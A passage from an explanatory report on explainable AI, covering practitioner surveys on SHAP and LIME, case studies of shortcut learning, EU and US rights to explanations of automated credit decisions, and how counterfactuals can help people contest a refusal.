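None of these reasons involves a test of the model, partly because the participants saw only charts and could not run anything. But the 14 people who had met conflicts at work, where they presumably could run the model, gave similar answers. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no clear way to decide, and only two suggested measuring something like fidelity.

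Choosing between explanations by intuition is a poor way to look for faults. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this could be a sign of bias in the data. Anyone who always keeps the more reasonable-looking explanation would miss that warning. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, some of whose authors worked at the AI company Arthur, treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging and validation checks. On that view, a conflict between two methods is a reason to run another test.

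### Surveys from 2024 to 2026

More recent surveys suggest that these habits have changed little. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Many questions allowed more than one answer.

| Question | Answer | People (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| What was the explanation for? | Understanding patterns in data | 20 |
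| | Increasing trust | 20 |
| | Debugging a model | 18 |
| | Complying with regulations | 3 |
| Why this method? | Easy to implement or well documented | 18 |
| | Popular | 16 |
| | Backed by rigorous research | 10 |
| How did you check it? | Compared it with expert knowledge | 15 |
| | Sanity checks | 13 |
| | Quantitative measures | 12 |
| | A study with users | 4 |
| | Did not check faithfulness, or assumed it | 8 |

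Feature attribution was again the most popular kind of method, and the 24 people who used it named 16 different techniques. Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same number had trouble explaining the results to end users. Even so, 26 found the methods moderately or significantly helpful.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations rarely influence real work, which seems to conflict with the fact that 26 of 34 people were satisfied. They point out that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and that Kaur and colleagues had already found data scientists enthusiastic about tools they misread. Both claims could also be true, because an explanation can help an engineer understand one problem without becoming part of any regular procedure. Thirteen people did report difficulty fitting explanations into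 their workflows.

The research literature gives practitioners little help in choosing a method. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% included a study with users. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, so these shares are approximate, but the gap is too wide for such errors to explain.

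People who work with text seem less satisfied. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people experienced in explaining language models, most of them in industry, held between December 2023 and September 2024. Of the 15, 73% reported low satisfaction with the methods they used, and their main difficulties included judging the quality of an explanation. The researchers contacted 94 experts to find these 15, so the others may hold different views. But the result is consistent with the experiments, in which LIME helped people predict a model's output on census records but not clearly on film reviews.

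For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 executives, developers, regulators and other finance professionals between April and November 2025. The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites, and considered a system without them a liability however transparent it was. In their view, speed and cost then determined whether a system was practical, while ease of understanding mattered most for whether staff would trust it, use it and be able to defend its results.

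Evite and colleagues also describe institutions that are trying out language models to turn SHAP values into prose for call-centre staff or compliance officers. The prose is easier to read than the numbers, but producing it adds a second step at which a plausible explanation can differ from what the credit model computed.

The largest survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covers companies rather than individuals. The Bank of England produced it with the Financial Conduct Authority, and it is the third of four such surveys so far. Of the 118 firms that responded, 75% already used AI, and 81% of those used some explanation method. General rankings of features were the most common, at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. More than half of the firms used three or more methods.

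SHAP is therefore a standard tool in UK finance. The survey does not show how often firms use it, because it counts a firm that explained one model once the same as a firm that explains every decision. Firms that use SHAP may also not fully understand their models. Of the firms that used or planned to use AI, only 34% said they understood it completely, while 46% reported a partial understanding, largely because other companies had supplied the models.

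### Faults that single explanations exposed

Case reports show how these methods help people when they work well. In the best-known case, LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on header words such as "Posting", a problem that its accuracy on held-out posts had not revealed. Checking the training data and deleting the words both confirmed this, and the classifier's poor results on web pages showed that the problem was not limited to single posts.

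The newsgroup classifier was a demonstration, but DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied a problem with medical consequences in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues doubted these results because the X-rays of infected patients typically came from different sources than those of uninfected patients, so a network could succeed by recognising the source.

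The researchers trained networks on such data and computed attribution maps for single X-rays. The maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that hospitals place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. To confirm this, they trained a second kind of network to make X-rays of uninfected patients look infected, and it altered the markings too. Swapping the markings between images also shifted the predictions. The networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

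The test at other hospitals would have revealed the failure without any explanation. The maps added a reason for the failure, which researchers need to collect better data. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that an external test would miss a shortcut that happened to work at the new hospital. The maps alone would have been weak evidence, because in the experiments with planted hospital tags, maps highlighted the tags even for networks that did not use them. The case is convincing because the researchers also changed the markings and looked at the effect.

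A company in the study by Bhatt and colleagues had a similar problem with software that detects drivers' facial expressions. It had trained one model to recognise smiles and another to recognise raised cheeks, using the same videos with different labels. Heatmaps for both models mainly highlighted the mouth. This was fine for smiles, but the cheek model had apparently learned to associate raised cheeks with smiling. Bhatt and colleagues do not describe a test that changed only the mouth or only the cheeks, so this diagnosis is plausible but less certain than the one for the X-rays. To limit such problems, the company trained separate models to detect signs that experts consider important, such as closed eyes or a yawn, and fed the models' outputs into a simple model that people could understand.

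The most detailed case reports on language models come from the laboratories that build them. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had already released, to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. They suspected a mechanism they had found using a question about Michael Jordan, in which features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" response. The attribution graph supported the explanation that recognising Karpathy's name had suppressed this response, although the model lacked the information to name a suitable paper.

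To confirm the explanation, the team suppressed the features for familiar names, and the model apologised for not being able to name a paper with confidence. The team also tried the reverse experiment with a less famous researcher, for whom the model had correctly declined to answer. Activating the same features was not enough to make it invent a paper. The graph therefore included something the mistake depended on, but not everything needed to produce such a mistake elsewhere.

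Researchers do not always take the last step. For example, Kang and colleagues only suggested an explanation for GPT-4o mini's mistake on the trolley problem.

All these reports describe successes. Engineers have little reason to write up the times when explanations taught them nothing or a convincing heatmap led them to the wrong cause, so we can't tell whether five published successes came from ten attempts or a thousand. Lindsey and colleagues are unusual in giving a rough success rate, but their figure of a quarter is the share of attempts that produced a satisfying graph, which may not be a correct one. Case reports also omit faults that nobody noticed because the explanations looked normal. The reports show that explanations of single outputs can expose real faults, but the experiments with planted faults are a better guide to how often this happens.

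### Why people set up each explanation for one question

Explanations can be wrong more often in debugging than in other uses and still be useful. Suppose only one in five explanations points to a real fault and each takes ten minutes to check. An engineer would find a fault every 50 minutes on average, which is a good use of the time. If a bank sent explanations of the same quality to 1,000 customers, 800 would receive a wrong one.

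The difference is that a developer can test an explanation at once by changing the input and running the model again. Suppose Ben's SHAP values give his lack of a job −7.5 points. The developer finds that giving him a job changes nothing, but adding savings as well raises his score to 80. The explanation was misleading, but after two runs the developer has learned that the two features count only together. Ben cannot run the bank's model, so he would know only that his lack of a job was given −7.5 points.

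The methods also need settings that suit the question, because settings that answer one question well may hide the answer to another. To find out why Ana scored higher than Ben, a developer uses Ben as the baseline, but to compare her with typical applicants, the developer uses an average. LIME could single out "Posting" because it switched individual words on and off. If it had switched whole paragraphs, it would have treated the header as one part and could not have shown which words mattered. For a driver's face, the useful parts are regions such as the mouth and cheeks. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, nine of the 34 people found it unclear how to choose these settings.

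People can adjust the settings until an explanation makes sense to them. This does little harm if they then test the explanation on the model, but otherwise they may stop at the one they expected.

Explanations of many outputs are also hard to combine. The company that analysed drivers' faces could learn something from the heatmaps for one video, but not from those for 100 million frames. Averaging the heatmaps was meaningless, since the same pixel can show a mouth in one frame and a window in another. The company considered sorting them into groups, but people would still have had to work out what each group meant. Explanations of tabular data are easier to combine, because a column such as income has the same meaning in every record. The credit company planned to average its Shapley values over everyone who received the same decision.

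Finally, routine use takes too much computation for many large models. Even with ContextCite, one of the less computationally demanding methods for language models, a service that gives a million answers a day would need 32 million additional runs to explain them all. SPEX would need hundreds of times as many. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that some techniques are unstable across inputs or hard to interpret consistently, so producing more explanations does not guarantee a better understanding. Attribution graphs also take time to read. At two hours per graph, one person would need about a year to read 1,000 of them.

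Limited access to models also restricts the use of these methods. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) notes that most methods for studying a model's internals need its weights and activations, which the owners of the most powerful models usually keep private. Outsiders therefore cannot trace an odd answer from such a model and must rely on the cases its developer chooses to investigate. The paper also notes that current findings are often too vague to act on. For example, a developer who learns that "layers 7 and 9 interact together" still does not know what to fix.

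Most of these obstacles are smaller for credit and fraud models. Their inputs are tables with fixed columns, and a firm can choose one baseline and keep it. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model in the Bank of England's survey, with 32% of all uses. Such models usually consist of decision trees, for which TreeSHAP computes exact values without sampling. A bank can therefore explain every decision, whereas a laboratory has to choose which of a language model's answers to trace.

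## Explanations owed to people affected by a decision

When a bank refuses Ben a loan, he may use an explanation of his score to decide what to change before he applies again, or to argue that the bank made a mistake. He usually cannot run the model to test the explanation, as a developer could, so it has to do more than suggest what to check next.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish three purposes such an explanation can serve. Recourse is guidance on getting a different decision in future, such as telling a rejected job applicant that one more internship would have led to an interview. Contestability means that people have enough information to demand that a past decision be revoked. Justification concerns whether an organisation should use the model at all, which depends on the model's overall record.

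The burden of proof also differs. An organisation has to show that its model is reliable, whereas a person who contests a decision has to find the error. If Ben learns that he needs both a job and savings, he knows what to work towards, but he still has no reason to think the refusal was wrong.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. This right covers at least decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Legal scholars disagreed about whether it amounted to a right to an explanation. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), one reason is that the regulation explicitly mentions an explanation only in a recital, which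 is part of its introduction.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the explanations owed to people affected by automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which found that she was not creditworthy. When CK asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and it gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing. If the referring court in Vienna was right about this, the explanation did not match even the one output it was supposed to explain.

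The Court held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of how the system worked and of its result. The agency had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she could understand which data it had used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. But a company must still explain its system even if the system is complex.

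An expert in the Vienna proceedings had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value that each factor contributed, and a list of scores that the same calculation had produced over a year, which would have let her check the explanation herself. The Court did not adopt the expert's proposal. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. A country cannot simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access. An independent body may therefore be able to examine a formula that the applicant never sees, which is similar to the audits that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend.

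The words "actually applied" suggest a standard close to faithfulness. However, the Court also said that the national court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation concerns only the model's outputs. A company can produce it by running its model on altered data, and an authority can check it the same way.

SHAP values do not provide this information, as the misleading value for Ben's lack of a job showed. The judgment does not mention SHAP or any other method, so companies still have to work out which methods meet the standard.

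### Newer duties in the EU, and the rule in the United States

Two other EU laws, the Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act (Article 86), now contain similar rights. The table's entry for the directive is based on the description in a blog article, SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), and its entry for Article 86 is based on the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*.

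| Law | Decisions covered | What people can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | At least those that a machine makes alone, with legal or similarly serious effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, as well as human intervention and a review |
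| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems and have serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |

The credit rules have applied since 20 November 2026. They cover more decisions than the GDPR does because the automated processing only has to be part of the assessment, so a bank cannot avoid them by having an employee approve the model's recommendation. The GDPR's condition is also less strict than it sounds. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, since a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

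Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date, but it is less clear when it starts to matter. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. It left Article 86 unchanged because that article belongs to a different chapter. But under the amended act, systems on the market before the high-risk rules start are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this also exempts a private bank's existing credit model from Article 86, possibly for years. So for now, the GDPR and the credit rules are a safer basis for requesting an explanation.

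Article 86 also requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision, which is different from a feature attribution. A bank could describe this role by stating that an employee refuses every applicant with a score below 50. This would help Ben understand the procedure, but not why he scored 20.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific reasons, or to tell them that they can ask for those reasons. For Ben, the reasons could be that he has no steady job and no savings. Both are true, but if he treated them as separate problems, he might find a job, apply again and get the same score. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes such notices as a remedy for not knowing why a decision went against you. It argues that people also need access to evidence, somewhere to challenge the decision, clear standards and effective remedies.

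Research has not yet closed the gap between these laws and the available methods. According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most academic work meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) scores individual methods against provisions of the AI Act, including Article 86. Faithful and robust methods often scored near the top. But the scores depend on context and assume careful implementation, and the paper acknowledges that a high score does not guarantee compliance.

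### What a financial supervisor might accept

Banks also have to explain their models to supervisors. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who wrote for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements in September 2025, list five limitations of the existing techniques:

| Limitation | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation misrepresents how the model reached its decision |
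| Instability and sensitivity | Small changes in the data lead to very different explanations |
| Inability to generalise | The explanation does not hold for a broader population or data set |
| No ground truth | Nobody has a universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete |
| Misleading interpretations | A misleading explanation looks plausible |

An explanation that does not generalise is a serious problem for a supervisor, who wants to know how a bank treats all its customers, but inaccuracy matters more to Ben because he has only one explanation.

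Most guidelines on how banks should manage their models predate the latest AI, and a strict reading could rule out many complex models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose requiring a bank to justify a complex model by comparing its performance with that of simpler ones under a range of conditions. If the complex model is clearly and significantly better, they would let a supervisor allow it even though it falls somewhat short of the standard for explanations.

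In return, the bank would have to add safeguards, including continuous monitoring, better data management, human oversight and frequent stability tests, some of them by outsiders. Automatic circuit breakers could stop the model in extreme situations. The proposal is stricter for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. Supervisors could limit these models to certain types of risk or set a minimum for the capital requirements they produce.

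This is a sensible approach to the risks a bank takes, because a supervisor can judge those from the model's results over thousands of loans. It does less for a person the bank has wrongly refused. A stability test would not reveal that the bank had recorded someone else's debt under Ben's name, and a model that is very accurate on average can still be wrong about him. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves note that existing guidelines do not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility towards the customers its models affect. In the EU, a supervisor's permission would also not remove the duty to explain, since the Court of Justice ruled that complexity does not excuse a failure to explain.

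### Should the model be readable in the first place?

Rudin would avoid these problems by using readable models for high-stakes decisions. The case for this is stronger here than in debugging, because Ben may spend a year acting on a wrong explanation, while a developer can discard one that turns out to be wrong.

One reply is that readable models may be less accurate, which also harms applicants. Suppose a complex model makes 500 wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants and a readable one makes 600. The readable model then makes 100 more wrong decisions but gives all 10,000 people reasons they can rely on. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a wrong decision does and how many errors people can get corrected once they know the real reasons.

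The accuracy gap between complex and simpler models may not exist, as Rudin's alternative to COMPAS shows. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the European Banking Authority for the view that there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and a report by Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute for the view that complex models are not always more accurate. They want banks to compare their models with simpler ones, which would settle the question for each model. Credit decisions mostly use tables of meaningful features, so it seems reasonable to make the bank prove that it needs a black box.

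The other reply is that no readable model works for some tasks. Nobody has a short list of rules that can summarise a legal document or recognise a tumour in a scan as well as a large neural network. For these tasks, following Rudin's advice would mean giving up the task or keeping the network out of the final decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise similar guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which says that insurers could use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models.

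Readable models also have limits. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so a decision tree with hundreds of branches is readable only in principle. Even someone who understands the bank's formula cannot tell from it whether the bank has the right data about them.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

Explanations help with debugging partly because the person who chooses the explanation wants it to be right. A bank that has refused someone may prefer an explanation that is hard to dispute. Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg, in a 2022 paper cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, argue that post-hoc explanations do not work when the parties' interests conflict. Such explanations are ambiguous, open to manipulation and unable to provide a single true set of reasons.

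The loan formula shows that a bank can take advantage of this ambiguity without lying. Ben's lack of a job lowers his score by 30 points when he is compared with Ana, by 7.5 points when he is compared with the average applicant, and not at all when he is compared with someone who has a job but no savings. All three SHAP values are correct, so the bank can choose whichever suits it.

The choice of comparison group could also hide the 10-point deduction for living in one district from the earlier example. A resident's value for the district is −5 points when the bank compares them with the average applicant, but zero when it compares residents only with one another. The bank could defend this as a fair comparison between similar people, and no resident would see the deduction.

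A regulator could prevent this trick by prescribing the baseline, but the bank could still choose between LIME and SHAP, or between different widths for LIME's neighbourhood. A test on the model itself is harder to evade, because an authority that changes only the district and reruns the model will find the 10-point difference whatever the bank wrote in its letters.

Von Luxburg now draws a similar conclusion from the theorem that most post-hoc explanations are informative only for simple models. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) has announced a talk by her in Paris on 9 December 2026 about what this means for the AI Act. According to the abstract, the result casts doubt on using post-hoc explanations of complex models in a legal context. She suggests adding a concrete, valid interpretation to each explanation to make it informative and useful.

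### Why an explanation may not be enough to contest a decision

Even an honest and accurate explanation may give Ben no grounds for a challenge. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, analyse why. They start from the decision-maker's own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it cannot know who will, so it approves everyone whose probability of repayment is above some threshold. A refusal can then be wrong in two ways:

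- It is wrong given the data if the applicant's true probability of repayment, based on those data, is above the threshold.
- It is wrong in fact if the applicant would have repaid.

Many legal scholars expect people to find errors by comparing an explanation with their common sense. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant with an income of £29,900, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved the same applicant with an income of £30,000. The applicant may reasonably feel that people with almost the same income deserve the same decision. If that is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. The intuition may also be mistaken. A lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old is legally an adult.

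LIME provides even weaker grounds for contesting a refusal. If its surrogate shows that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval, most people would suspect a fault. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if this suspicion is correct and the surrogate fits well enough, the model's probability must be wrong for some input near the applicant. But that error may be too small to change any decision, or it may affect somebody else. Their similar result for anchors is that they can show some nearby decision is wrong, but not that the applicant's own is. Since most models make errors somewhere, a bank could accept all these findings and still stand by its refusal.

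They propose three other kinds of evidence. The first is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models in the same way, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and 30 of them approve Ben while 70 refuse him. If the data justify approving him, 70% of the models are wrong, and if they justify refusing him, 30% are wrong. The probability that a randomly chosen model is wrong about him therefore has a lower limit:

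P(wrong) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

For Ben, the limit is 30%. This is a good reason for a person to review his case, since the refusal depended partly on chance. It is a weaker reason to reverse the decision, because the smaller of the two shares can never exceed 50%, so the limit cannot show that the refusal is more likely wrong than right.

An applicant has a much stronger case when the data are incorrect. If the bank has no record of Ana's savings, her score is 20 and the bank refuses her. With the correct record, the same model gives her 80. To stand by the refusal, the bank would have to argue that its own model is unreliable.

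A person affected by a decision can supply relevant facts that were not among the model's inputs. If a program flags a student's essay for cheating, the student could produce early drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that additional evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the predictions make the best possible use of it. In practice, a bank does not have a model for every kind of evidence, so an applicant has to persuade a person.

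Much of this assumes that the bank wants to correct its mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that many real disputes are adversarial, and they leave open who should then provide the evidence and who should mediate.

### What a counterfactual can do for one applicant

Despite these objections, explanations of single decisions can still be useful to the people concerned. Suppose the bank tells Ben, "With a steady job and savings, and no other changes, you would have scored 80, and we would have approved the loan." This statement is exactly true, and the bank can check it with one run of the model. It does not matter to Ben that it reveals little about other applicants or the formula as a whole.

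A counterfactual makes a claim about only two inputs, Ben's own and the altered one, so it avoids most of the trouble with surrogates and remains true however complex the model is. It is also easier to understand. Huang and Grote cite critics who doubt that laypeople can interpret other explanations without some knowledge of statistics and of the field, whereas psychologists find that children learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how the past could have gone differently.

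To give Ben recourse, the statement has to stay true long enough for him to act on it. If the bank replaces its model next year, he could find a job, build up savings and still be turned down. He also has to be able to make the change, and a single counterfactual may leave out an easier one. Huang and Grote therefore mention proposals to offer people several options that suit their circumstances.

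A counterfactual can sometimes also help a person contest a decision. If the bank tells Ana that it would have approved her if she had savings, and she does have savings, she knows that its records are wrong. But this works only if the explanation mentions the incorrect feature. If the bank has recorded a debt that is not hers, and the smallest change that reverses the decision is a slightly higher income, the explanation will mention only her income. This is one reason Huang and Grote are pessimistic about using counterfactuals in their present form to find errors in data.

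They suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. Freiesleben and colleagues propose something similar and add that applicants should see the data the bank used. With three attempts, Ben could make the same checks as a developer and be equally protected against a misleading SHAP value.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people a right to this kind of access. The Court of Justice did not go that far, but its remark about variations in the data gives that reading some support. Banks may object that outsiders could use such queries to work out a secret formula. The loan formula covers only eight kinds of applicant, so eight queries would reveal it completely, but three would not. For a model with a hundred features, a handful of queries per applicant would reveal very little unless many applicants pooled their results.
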